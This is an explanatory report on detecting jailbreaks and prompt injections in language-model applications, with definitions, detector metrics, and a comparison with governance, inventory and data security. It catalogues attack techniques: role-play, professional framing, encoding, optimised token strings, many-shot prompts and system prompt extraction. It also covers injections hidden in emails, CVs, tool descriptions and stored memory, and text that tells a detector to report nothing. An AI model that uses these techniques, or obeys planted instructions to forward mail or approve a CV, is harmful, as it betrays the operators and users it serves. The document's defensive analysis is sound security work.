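# Detecting jailbreaks and prompt injections in applications built on language models

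## What jailbreak and prompt-injection detectors are asked to decide

A large language model is a program that takes text and produces a likely continuation. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train the models. Other companies, called operators, build applications on them, such as customer-service assistants, search tools that summarise web pages, email clients that draft replies, and coding tools that edit files. People can attack these applications using only text. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets the model to produce something its developer forbids. A prompt injection is text that makes an application follow an attacker's instructions against the intent of its operator or user. A detector checks an input, an output or a planned action while the application runs, and classifies it as an attack or not.

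### Instructions and data in one stream

At each step, the application assembles a text called the context and sends it to the model. The context usually opens with a system prompt, in which the operator describes the task. The user's messages follow, then any documents the application has retrieved and the results of any tools it has called. An agent is an application in which the model chooses and carries out actions through tools. It adds new results to the context at every step, so much of a long context may come from people neither the operator nor the user knows. Software splits the whole text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts the next token from all those before it.

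David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a tool for recruiters. The operator instructs the model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, and the application then pastes in the CV. A candidate who hides a line in the file telling the model to approve it may get an approval, because the model can act on that line as though the recruiter had written it.

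SQL injection exploits a similar confusion in older software. A visitor types database commands into a web form, and the site pastes them into its own query. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database never treats the text as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix because they only predict the next token. Training a model to rank some instructions above others, or marking which parts of its input are data, makes attacks harder but doesn't enforce a boundary between instructions and data.

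Current chat models receive role tags, which label the text that follows as coming from the system prompt, the user, a tool or the model itself. Training teaches the model to give each source a different level of authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how these tags affect the model's internal activations. They wrapped the same passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a small classifier to identify the tag from the activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the differences that the tags caused.

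They then applied it to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a model from OpenAI, and found that how a passage sounded affected its score more than its tags did. The passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% on average as reasoning with correct tags and 83% with no tags. When the researchers wrapped the entire conversation in tags for user text, those passages still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

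One gardening conversation is weak evidence, but Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in other models and link it to real failures. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion about roles to 70% where it found the most. This is a problem for anyone building a detector, because the application has exact information about where each passage came from, but the model uses it poorly.

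### Who attacks whom

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are most clearly distinguished by who is attacking and whose intent they work against. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe a jailbreak as a user working against the intent of the model's designer, and a prompt injection as a bad actor turning the system against the intent of its user. They add that jailbreaks usually aim to produce content that is harmful to the public, while injections target particular people by leaking their data, changing their files or sending email in their name.

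That definition of injection fits indirect injection, in which the attacker places text in something the application will read, such as a web page, an email or a tool result. In direct injection, the user types the text and the victim is the operator. Suppose an airline runs an assistant on a licensed model. A passenger who coaxes the assistant into explaining how to build a weapon has jailbroken it, because the model's developer forbids that content everywhere. A passenger who gets it to print the airline's confidential system prompt has carried out a direct injection, which harms the airline even though the developer may have no rule against it. If the assistant follows hidden instructions in a hotel review and forwards a passenger's booking to a stranger, the injection is indirect and harms the passenger.

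Whether an attack is a jailbreak or an indirect prompt injection determines where a detector has to look and how the application should respond to an alarm. Blocking the user makes sense after a jailbreak, but after an indirect injection it punishes the victim, whose own message was innocent. Some cases are hard to classify. For example, an attacker can plant text on a website and wait for someone to copy it into a chatbot, so that the user's own message contains text written by a third party.

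Usage in the field is much less tidy than this:

- OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025), from a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of security risks, classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection and notes that people often use the words interchangeably. The foundation's August 2026 edition, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports it, counts any input that alters the model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend, even when a legitimate user supplied it. On that wording an injection needs no attacker.
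- *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) goes by technique: a jailbreak disguises a malicious prompt as a benign one, and an injection disguises user input as system-level instructions.
- Ye and colleagues give the name "chat jailbreaks" to injections that arrive through the user's messages, with a footnote conceding that jailbreaking is broader. Other writers go further and call every direct attack a jailbreak.

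Simon Willison, the programmer who popularised the term "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it when they meant jailbreaking (Willison, 2024). His test, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, is whether an application has joined trusted and untrusted text. If it has not, there is no injection, whatever the user typed. Sander Schulhoff wrote on Learn Prompting in February 2024 that he had treated jailbreaking as a subset of injection until a public exchange with Willison and others changed his mind. Because people use the term differently, two detectors of "prompt injection" may have been tested on quite different attacks, in which case their scores are not comparable.

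### How the attacks got their names

In May 2022 Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported prompt injection to OpenAI, calling it "command injection". It became widely known that September, when Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter. He asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to drop the task and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, and did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks.

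Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name a day later, by analogy with SQL injection. He hoped for a similar fix, in which an interface would take the instruction and the data as separate inputs. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already did this and was still vulnerable. By April 2023 Willison had added a note to the post saying that such a separation was extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures.

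People soon used prompt injection on a live system, a recruitment start-up's Twitter bot that answered any mention of remote work. They got it to recite its instructions and to threaten the president. Those outcomes match the two aims that Perez and Ribeiro set out in 2022 and that *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) repeats: prompt leaking, which extracts the system prompt, and goal hijacking, which replaces the application's task with the attacker's. People were already proposing a second AI prompt to detect injections. Willison reprints an example by Marco Buono in which the attack text also told the detector not to report an injection, and the detector reported that none had taken place.

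Jailbreaking became popular soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, as users found that they could get around its content rules with role-play and invented scenarios. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker with no access to the victim's application leaves instructions in text that the application might read. Until then, almost everyone had assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake and colleagues showed that instructions hidden from the human reader on a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when the user had the page open beside it. They also demonstrated related attacks on code-completion tools and on test applications built with GPT-4.

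### Scores, thresholds and errors

Any detector can be written as a function s that assigns a numerical score s(x) to an item x. The item may be one message, a retrieved document, the whole context, or an action an agent is about to take. The detector raises an alarm when s(x) exceeds a threshold t. Some detectors output only yes or no, which is a score with two values.

The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that raise one. The invented counts below show one detector at two thresholds.

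| Inputs | Total | Alarms at t = 0.5 | Alarms at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 50 | 5 |

At the lower threshold, the detector catches 90 of 100 attacks (a 90% detection rate) and wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 benign inputs (a 5% false-positive rate). Raising the threshold cuts the false-positive rate to 0.5% but increases the number of missed attacks from 10 to 40. Because the operator can trade one kind of error for the other by changing the threshold, a detection rate is of little use without the false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are real also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all traffic that is attacks.

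To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-positive rate as the threshold t varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1. In the table, 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs make 100,000 pairs. The two thresholds divide the scores into three bands. The attack is in a higher band than the harmless input in 88,200 pairs, and both are in the same band in another 11,150. Counting those 11,150 as ties gives an AUC of (88,200 + 5,575)/100,000, or about 0.94. The same detector misses 40% of attacks at the threshold where it flags one harmless input in 200. Its AUC is still high because the AUC averages over every possible threshold,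 including many that no operator could tolerate.

Tests of whole systems tend to report the attack success rate instead, which is the share of attempts, or of attack goals, that succeed with the defence in place. This rate can be lower than the share of attacks the detector misses, because an attack that gets past the detector still fails if the model does not act on it.

### Three questions behind one label

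All these measures depend on someone having already sorted the inputs into attacks and harmless ones. They can sort by whether the text is an attack, whether it would work on this model, or whether the content it asks for is harmful, and these criteria often give different results.

Goodside's translation example was a successful attack, but the output was a harmless taunt, which a filter for dangerous content isn't designed to stop. The hidden line in the CV is even more innocuous, since recruiters approve CVs every day. It is an attack because the candidate wrote it, not the recruiter. A detector that receives only the sentence can't determine whether it is an attack. Nor can it distinguish an injection from the same words quoted in a security newsletter to explain how the attack works.

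A prompt can also contain harmful content without being a working attack. Ye and colleagues gave six OpenAI models 313 plainly worded harmful requests, and the success rate was between 0% and 4%. Whoever labels the data decides whether such a request counts as an attempted jailbreak or merely a forbidden question.

Whether an attack works depends on the model and changes with each new version. Nasr and colleagues note that researchers commonly test defences on fixed collections of known attack prompts, which worked against some earlier model when they were published. A detector gets full credit for flagging such a prompt even if the model it protects would have resisted it. A model's resistance may also be narrower than it looks. Ye and colleagues distinguish a model that ignores an injected command because it recognises the text as outside data from one that has only learned to refuse a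 familiar pattern. Only the first should resist unfamiliar wording. In their experiments, rephrasing injected text to keep its meaning but remove the style of the role it imitated cut average success from 61% to 10%, yet a detector that judges text by its meaning would score both versions the same.

Whether a detector is right to flag a request can depend on what it is asked to decide, as a dispute in June 2026 shows. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic, which understood the reason to be a reported jailbreak of Fable 5, shut both models off for all customers. Willison (2026) collects the account of Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic had shown the government's report. The testers gave the model code with known or planted flaws. It refused to review the code for security issues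 but complied when they asked it to "fix this code", and they then turned the output by hand, in several steps, into scripts that tested the patches. The request therefore worked, and the result had some possible use to an attacker, but Moussouris denied that it was an attack and said the model had worked as intended. If she is right, flagging the request would be a false alarm, as would flagging any programmer who pastes in a faulty function and asks for a repair.

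## How detection differs from AI governance, inventory and data security

People often use "AI security" to mean both detection and the other work companies do to keep their language models safe, such as AI governance, inventory and data security. AI governance means deciding who may use which AI system for what purpose, and who is responsible for the result. An inventory lists the company's models and agents, the accounts they run under, and the connectors that link them to mailboxes, file stores and outside services. Data security means controlling who may read which data and where the data may go. A company can do all three well and still be unable to recognise a prompt injection.

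### One message, four kinds of work

At a hypothetical company, the finance staff use a mail assistant that runs on a licensed model. It reads each employee's inbox, writes summaries and drafts, and can send mail from the employee's account. One morning a clerk receives an invoice from an unfamiliar supplier. The message contains an instruction to the assistant, in white text on a white background, to forward every message about payments to an outside address. The clerk sees an ordinary invoice and asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The application then puts the whole message, including the hidden instruction, into the model's context.

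The invoice example is based on one in *Beware the poisoned prompt*, an article by Collard, an executive at the security-training company KnowBe4. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks and defences from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a similar case in which an injection makes a mail client forward messages to the attacker.

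Months earlier, a governance committee approved the assistant for the finance department, made one manager responsible for it, and perhaps required staff to read each draft before it was sent. The committee knew the tool's purpose, the vendor's promises and how much risk the company would accept. It knew nothing about this invoice, and its approval remains valid even while the assistant forwards the mail. The committee can also miss tools that staff never submitted for approval.

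The inventory lists the assistant with its model version, its mail connector and the account it uses. From that entry, the security team can work out that strangers' text reaches the model through the inbox, and can decide what to patch or switch off when a supplier announces a flaw. The attack changes no component, so every field may still be correct on the morning it happens. Inventories are more likely to fail by leaving systems out. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) reports that security experts found many organisations already running agents that their IT and security teams didn't know about.

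The company's data-security rules let the assistant read and send anything the clerk may. A rule against automated mail to outside addresses would stop the forwarding, even if nobody recognised the invoice as an attack. Without that rule, the mail server receives a normal request from an authorised account and cannot check whether the clerk wanted it. The assistant is then what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none.

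A detector works on the invoice itself. While the clerk waits, it can score either the message before the model reads it or the planned forwarding before any mail is sent. If the score exceeds the threshold, the application can drop the invoice from the context and warn the clerk. If the attacker has worded the hidden line like routine accounts business, the score may stay below the threshold. The detector can also wrongly block a genuine supplier who asks for payment notices to go to a new address.

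The attacker's aim affects which of these measures helps. Vassilev and colleagues also describe injections that make a system write false summaries, and others that tell a mail client to send the same attack to everyone in the user's address book. A rule about outside addresses wouldn't stop copies going to colleagues, or a summary that gives the wrong bank account for the invoice, because in that case the assistant has read only what it is allowed to read and has sent nothing. A person or a program has to examine the text to catch the false summary.

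The times in this table are rough, and they assume a company like the one in the example.

| Activity | Unit of decision | Time allowed | Output | Does an opponent choose the input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | One use of a system by one group of staff | Weeks or months | Approval, conditions, a named owner | Rarely: staff and vendors supply it |
| Inventory | One model, agent, connector or account | Hours or days | An entry in a record | Rarely, though an attacker may tamper with a component |
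| Data security | One request to read, change or send data | Milliseconds | Permission or refusal | Partly: an injection can prompt the request but does not set the rule |
| Detection | One text or planned action | From a fraction of a second to a few seconds | A score, and an alarm or no alarm | Yes, and the opponent can revise it after a failure |

Some data-security products blur the distinction between the last two rows. Like a detector, a filter that scans outgoing mail for card numbers or salary tables classifies text and makes mistakes. But it searches for sensitive content, which a hidden instruction may not contain.

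### What an auditor can check

An auditor can settle most questions about this company's governance by asking for documents. The documents show whether the committee approved the assistant for finance and whether the approval names an owner. To check the inventory, the auditor searches the company's systems and compares the findings with the list.

An auditor can check exactly whether a model file matches its inventory record. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), in its guidance on inventories of AI components, recommends recording a hash value for each model. A hash is a short string that an algorithm computes from a file, and changing even one number in the model produces a different string. The auditor recomputes the hash of the model in use and compares it with the record. A match shows only that this is the recorded file, which could still contain hidden weaknesses. Vassilev and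 colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit a model's weights for such weaknesses as they often can with open-source software.

The auditor can test access rules in a similar way. If a rule forbids the assistant to send mail outside the company, the auditor can have the assistant try. The mail server checks only the recipient's address, so one blocked message is good evidence that it will block others sent outside the company, whatever wording an attacker uses.

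Detection is much harder to audit. Documents can show that the company bought a detector, switched it on and kept its logs, but to judge whether it works, the auditor has to estimate its error rates from a test. Suppose the auditor sends 200 test injections and the detector flags every one. If its true miss rate were p, the probability of that result would be (1 − p)^200, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 1.5%. The auditor can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the detector misses at most 1.5% of injections like those in the test.

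The 1.5% is sound only for attacks "like those in the test". The calculation treats future attacks as random draws from the same pool as the 200 messages, but a real attacker has every reason to write something that the pool lacks. An attacker who can see which messages get through can also keep rewriting until one does. The figure may therefore be of little use in judging the next invoice.

Many detectors are language models. Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers can target these detectors too, and that the detectors may tend to fail when the model they monitor does. An invoice whose wording misleads the assistant may mislead the detector for the same reason. A rule that checks only the recipient's address does not have this weakness, because it does not interpret the message.

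Governance and inventory can be difficult too. A committee's documents can be complete even though nobody follows them, and a search of the company's network won't find an agent that an employee runs on a personal account. But in those cases, somebody could establish the facts that the record gets wrong. In the invoice example, the attacker wrote the evidence to make the detector reach the wrong answer.

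### How current documents divide the work

NIST splits the subject between two publications. One is its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, which groups an organisation's work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The "govern" function calls for a mechanism to inventory the organisation's AI systems.

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues adopts the framework's concepts of security, resilience and robustness, then classifies attacks and the defences against them. They deliberately leave out how organisations should weigh these attacks in decisions about using AI, and they don't recommend an acceptable level of risk. They list detection among many measures for a running system, along with formatting prompts specially, rewriting users' input, logging and limiting the number of queries. They say detection may add assurance as one layer among several. They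 add that, because current defences don't offer full protection, designers may build systems on the assumption that injection is possible.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, treats governance as a management system. An organisation sets policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and reviews its own performance, and an outside body can certify that it does so. The certificate covers only those processes, so a certified company may have followed its documented procedures and still chosen a weak detector, or decided that it doesn't need one.

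Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closer to a legal duty to detect attacks. It requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack, including inputs designed to make the model err. A prompt injection plausibly fits that description, although the article does not use the term and sets no minimum detection rate. The requirements also apply only to high-risk systems, a category that usually includes tools for screening job applicants but not office mail assistants.

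The guidance on inventories is newer. A software bill of materials lists a program's components, with their versions and makers. A 2026 update to the minimum contents of such lists, available from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), applies to all software and states that AI systems may need additional entries. In May 2026, the G7 supplied a set of these entries in seven clusters, covering the record itself, the system as a whole, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. The entries for the whole system include its components, the flow of data between them and the interfaces of any outside services. A complete list for the mail assistant would therefore include the mail connector and any link to web search.

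The guidance creates no obligations, but Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's note, suggests that following it could help companies meet some duties under the EU AI Act. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects the list's contents to change as the technology develops. Even a longer list would not cover the invoice, because the list describes only a system's parts and connections.

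OWASP's lists cut across all this because they rank risks, and one risk may call for several kinds of work. SC Media gives the order of the August 2026 list for LLM applications:

- Prompt injection comes first, and it is the entry that detectors address.
- Sensitive information disclosure comes second and is mostly a matter for data security. As Infosecurity Magazine explains, it often begins when users enter personal or financial data that the model later exposes, so it needs no attacker.
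- Excessive agency, in third place, means that an application has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task requires. Correcting that takes a governance decision about the task and then tighter access rules.
- Supply chain risks are fourth, and a company can't manage those without knowing which components it has.

Even for the first entry, OWASP puts restricting the model ahead of detecting attacks. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it advises assuming an attacker will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and restricting what the model may do and what its outputs may reach. The first entry in OWASP's separate list for agentic applications, from December 2025, is agent goal hijack, in which an attacker changes what an agent is working towards. That list has a similar emphasis. Aikido, a security vendor, summarises its principle of "least agency" as granting an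 agent only the autonomy that safe, bounded tasks require. OWASP (2026) also announced in September that it had been given an Agent Control Standard, to extend its guidance towards enforcing controls while agents run.

### The case for doing the other three first

On this evidence, a security team with a small budget might reasonably leave detection until last. A detector protects only the places where someone has installed it. If the sales team has connected a second assistant to a shared inbox and told nobody, the detector on the finance assistant won't check the emails that the second assistant reads. The data-flow entries in the G7 guidance cover outside services and two-way links to the web, so they nearly map where strangers' text can enter.

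Access to data also determines how much harm a missed attack can do. Suppose 50 injections a year reach the company's assistants, the detector misses one in five, and every missed attack exposes all the mail the assistant can read. With 20,000 messages in each mailbox, the ten misses expose 200,000 messages. A detector that misses one in ten would halve that to 100,000. Keeping the old detector but limiting the assistant to the last month's mail, say 500 messages, would reduce it to 5,000. The numbers are invented, but the gap between the two improvements is plausible, because a company can often cut an assistant's access fortyfold but can rarely cut a detector's errors by as much.

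Detection also depends on governance, because someone has to choose the threshold. Whether clerks should tolerate one wrongly blocked invoice a day to stop one more attack a year depends on the company's appetite for risk, which Vassilev and colleagues call highly contextual. Someone must also be responsible for reading the alarms and have the authority to switch the assistant off.

These are good reasons to do the other work first, but weaker reasons to stop there, because staff will want assistants that can search old mail and answer customers. A company that agrees is permitting actions that are harmful only when an attacker directs them. The false bank account needed only permission to read the message. Tighter access can't remove that risk without removing the summaries, so the company must use a detector, have a person check the invoice, or accept the loss. Alarms can also improve the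 company's other records. For example, an alarm from an unlisted mailbox shows the security team a gap in its inventory.

### What the World Economic Forum's survey measured

Companies' own reports of their practices and fears also provide evidence, mostly about governance. One large recent survey appears in the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, published in January 2026. According to AllMind AI, a news aggregator, the Forum surveyed 804 leaders in 92 countries, including 316 chief information security officers.

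The report states that 87% of respondents "identified AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk" of 2025, but the figure probably refers to the share who thought these vulnerabilities had increased. The Forum's press release, *Cyber-Enabled Fraud Is Now One of the Most Pervasive Global Threats* (2026), describes it that way, and the report's accompanying chart is about whether respondents thought cyber risks had increased or decreased over the year. A respondent who thought that AI vulnerabilities had grown slightly and fraud enormously would be among the 87% without considering AI the fastest-growing risk. On this reading, the survey did not measure how much respondents thought AI vulnerabilities had grown.

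Collard repeats the 87% in the article with the invoice, but describes the vulnerabilities as "including prompt injection", words that aren't in the Forum's sentence. The report's discussion of AI security mentions prompt injection once, in a box about agents, as one way agents might be open to manipulation. The 87% doesn't show how many respondents were thinking of prompt injection.

The answers about generative AI are also hard to interpret. Data leaks were the leading concern for 34% of respondents, up from 22% in the previous year's survey, and attackers' advancing capabilities for 29%, down from 47%. An injection that forwards a clerk's email is both a data leak and an attack, so a respondent worried about it could have chosen either answer. The change in the figures therefore may not reflect a shift of attention from attackers to data security.

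In the survey, the share of organisations that assess the security of their AI tools rose from 37% to 64% in a year. Of all organisations, 40% review their tools periodically and 24% do so once, while roughly a third have no process for checking AI security before deployment. This is decent evidence that governance is spreading, but the organisations are describing themselves, and an "assessment" might be anything from a form that the vendor fills in to a month of attacks by specialists.

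The report also says that 77% of organisations have adopted AI for cybersecurity, chiefly to detect phishing, respond to intrusions and anomalies, and analyse users' behaviour. The figure doesn't measure how many have a detector for attacks on their own AI applications.

A survey of this kind could not show whether such detectors work, however well the Forum worded its questions. Calculating a detection rate requires counting the attacks that were missed, but security chiefs know only about alarms and any damage that was discovered. A chief whose detector misses every injection that causes no noticed damage may therefore report fewer attacks than one with a better detector.

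OWASP compiled its 2026 list from practitioners' judgements and a large body of incident data. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the two sources agreed closely on sensitive information disclosure, but practitioners ranked prompt injection first, while on raw incident counts it would have missed the top ten. OWASP attributes the low count to teams fighting injection hard, so that few clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if injections were rarer than practitioners believe, or if most victims never noticed them.

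## The attacks a deployed application has to handle

Attacks differ in the channel that carries the text, the technique that gets the model to act on it, and the attacker's goal, and these can vary independently. An attacker who wants an airline's assistant to reveal another passenger's booking can type into the chat window or plant text in a hotel review that the assistant will read. Either way, the attacker can make the request openly, encode it, or disguise it as a message from the airline's IT department. These six attacks share one goal, but a detector that catches one of them may miss the other five.

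A detector has to look in the channel the attack comes through, and what it can find there depends on the technique. The attacker's goal matters most once the model has answered. An attacker who wants forbidden content needs the model to print it, so a detector can search the output. Stolen data has to leave through an email, a link or some other action. But if the attacker wants only a false summary, or a good score for a weak CV, the output may look exactly like a genuine one.

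### Attacks that the user types

Many users attack with fiction, asking the model to play a character who has no rules or putting a forbidden request into a novel, a game or an imaginary experiment. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) gave 48 master's students in Rome two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian language model. The students used role-play or an invented setting in 696 of 1,364 conversations and succeeded in 15% of those, compared with 6% when they asked directly. Most conversations combined several techniques, so the fiction may not explain the whole difference.

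In a role-play attack, the user gives the model a persona, claims that the usual rules don't apply, and asks for something the model would refuse outside the story. Novelists, text-game players and people rehearsing a difficult conversation also assign personas, so a detector has to judge what the user wants the character to say.

Attacks that use professional framing contain fewer signs that they are attacks. The user claims to be a security tester, a researcher or a supplier, and asks for something such a person might need. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Together they let through 87% of attempts with 28 business-framed prompts written for the study, compared with 8% to 24% in the categories of a well-known public collection.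 In one of the new prompts, a supposed vendor asks how to get access to a company's vendor database, which a real vendor could ask in the same words.

Encoding and obfuscation change how a text looks, but the model can still recover its meaning. Users misspell or space out words, swap in look-alike letters from another alphabet, write in Base64 (a standard way of representing data as letters and digits), or choose a language with little text online. A common explanation for why these attacks work is that safety training included fewer examples in these forms than the model's general training did. Mixed alphabets and odd spacing are easy to measure, but programmers paste Base64 for ordinary reasons, and a detector that treats a rare language as suspicious will mostly flag the people who speak it. These attacks succeeded 9% of the time in Rome, the lowest rate of any attack family. A model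 as small as Minerva may have failed to decode them, so the figure is a poor guide to larger models.

Machine-optimised strings leave the clearest trace. A program with access to a model's weights searches for a run of tokens that, added to a forbidden request, makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The resulting string often works on other models too. It usually looks like gibberish, so it tends to have high perplexity, a measure of how badly a reference model predicts a text. A perplexity of 1,000 means that predicting each token was, on average, as hard as picking from 1,000 equally likely tokens. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites a measurement in which nearly 90% of strings from GCG, a widely used search method, scored above 1,000. The strings are also fragile. Changing a tenth of their characters cut the success rate below 1% in another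 study the paper cites.

Serial numbers, log files and compressed code can look just as improbable. A perplexity filter also fails to detect fluent attacks. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 jailbreak prompts from public sources, all in readable prose, and their filter raised no alarm in 3,000 trials.

Some attacks rely on length. In many-shot jailbreaking, the user fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers forbidden questions, and the model continues the pattern. A detector can look for the length and the repeated format, but a developer's long list of worked examples has both. Detectors can also fail on long inputs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how Google uses activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short inputs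 failed on long ones, and training on long inputs raised the cost more than tenfold.

In system prompt extraction, the user tries to obtain the operator's instructions, which may contain business rules or the names of internal tools. The user asks the model to repeat, translate or summarise the text that came before the conversation. Extraction is often easier to detect in the output than in the request, because the operator can search the output for passages from the system prompt. That search fails if the model translates the prompt or reveals it in small pieces. The request may also be harmless, since a user who asks the assistant to repeat the instructions may mean the assembly steps it gave two messages earlier. Giarrusso and colleagues excluded extraction from their detection test because they considered it subjective to judge malicious intent in such cases.

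### Attacks through content that the application reads

Attackers can also use all these techniques in injected content, but often they only need to make the text appear to come from a plausible sender. AgentDojo is a public test suite in which tools return injected text to an agent. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reports that AgentDojo's strongest attack presents the injected task as a message from the user.

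An instruction alone is weak evidence of an attack because ordinary content often contains instructions, such as a request to forward an email, the steps in a manual, or a suggested fix in an error message. The evidence is stronger when the instruction is addressed to an AI system, invisible to a human reader, or unrelated to the user's request.

| Channel | How the attacker's text gets in | Possible trace | Harmless text that looks similar |
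|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | The attacker owns the page or posts a comment or review | Invisible text, or sentences addressed to an assistant | Labels for screen readers, articles about prompt injection |
| Email | Anyone who knows the address can send one | A request to the assistant, not to the recipient | "Please forward this to accounts" |
| Document | An applicant, supplier or customer supplies the file | Tiny text, hidden layers, odd comments or metadata | Templates that tell people how to fill them in |
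| Tool result | The attacker controls a record that the tool returns, such as a support ticket | A command where the tool normally returns data | An error message with instructions for trying again |
| Tool description | The tool's supplier writes it and can later change it | Orders about other tools, or a demand for data the tool doesn't need | A note that one tool has to run before another |
| Stored memory | An earlier injection makes the assistant save a note | A standing order that the user never gave | A real preference, such as always copying in a colleague |
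| Image or audio | The attacker puts words in a picture or recording, or makes changes that people don't notice | Text that appears after transcription, though subtle changes may leave none | Screenshots, slides, road signs, voice notes |
| Message from another agent | An agent that has followed an injection passes it on | A request outside the sender's role | Ordinary delegation of work |

Tool descriptions need particular care because the model typically receives them before it calls any tool, so an agent can act on a malicious description without ever using that tool. Scanning a description only at installation isn't enough if the supplier can change it later.

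When an assistant stores memory between conversations, an attack can cause damage long after it enters the application. For example, an assistant might read a poisoned document in March, save a note from it, and act on that note in June during an unrelated conversation. A detector that checks only the June conversation finds a short note with no record of where it came from. The application can keep that record by storing the source with each note.

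Messages between agents can also obscure where their content came from. When one agent summarizes a web page for another that can make payments, the summary may include an attacker's request. The second agent then receives that request from a trusted source, perhaps without the odd wording or invisible text that a detector might have flagged on the page. A text detector can't score images or audio until another program transcribes them, and the model may pick up words that the transcription misses.

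Some attacks on content contain no instruction. The attacker supplies a false fact and claims that a reliable tool produced it, which may lead the model to give it more weight. The false bank account in the invoice example could work this way, and a detector that searches for commands would miss it.

Pramod and colleagues tested whether it is better to judge the text or the agent's response to it. They ran LLM judges, which are language models prompted to detect attacks, on simulated transcripts. A judge's AUC on injections was 0.52, close to chance, when it scored the intent of all the tasks in a transcript together, but 0.985 when it received the same transcript and rated only the agent's current action.

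The gap is partly due to how the transcripts were labelled. Every transcript in this part of the test contained an injection, and the researchers counted a transcript as harmless if the agent refused to follow it. A judge that flagged every transcript containing injected text would therefore do no better than chance. An operator who wants to stop an assistant from forwarding mail can reasonably judge only the agent's actions, but an operator who wants to remove poisoned files from a shared drive needs to be alerted even when the agent ignores the injection.

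### Attacks aimed at the detector

An attacker who expects a detector can write text that the model will follow and the detector will pass. The simplest case is the 2022 example, in which the attacker instructed the detector to report nothing. Attackers can also exploit differences between what the detector and the model receive. For example, if the detector reads only the beginning of a long file, the attacker can put the instruction near the end.

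A detector that is itself a language model may produce the requested material instead of classifying the request. Two of the ten guard models Young tested sometimes did this, one in 14% of its responses and the other in 11%, although Young identified most of these cases automatically and checked only a sample by hand. If the application shows the detector's output to anyone, that person could obtain forbidden content from it. Operators can prevent this by accepting only a fixed set of labels from the detector.

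Other attackers set off the detector on purpose. A competitor could post a product review full of familiar attack phrases so that a shopping assistant refuses to read the page. Someone could put the same phrases in an email to make an assistant reject a whole batch of messages, or send thousands of such emails to overwhelm the staff who review alarms. One sign of this may be an attack that would gain nothing if the model obeyed it, but a security newsletter that quotes example attacks shows the same sign. Lowering the detection threshold to catch more real attacks also makes it easier to cause false alarms deliberately.

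Attackers who can see which messages get through leave a series of nearly identical messages, but so do honest users who keep rewording a question that was wrongly flagged.

### Why scoring one message at a time fails

In a many-turn attack, the user spreads a forbidden request over several turns. Crescendo, a widely studied example, starts with a neutral question and moves towards the goal in small steps. *PsychoPass* (2026) describes an automated version in which a program bases each new message on the model's previous answer, while another model scores how close the answer comes to the goal. By the end, the user may only need to ask for more detail about the last answer. That final message can look harmless by itself because the dangerous meaning comes from the model's own replies.

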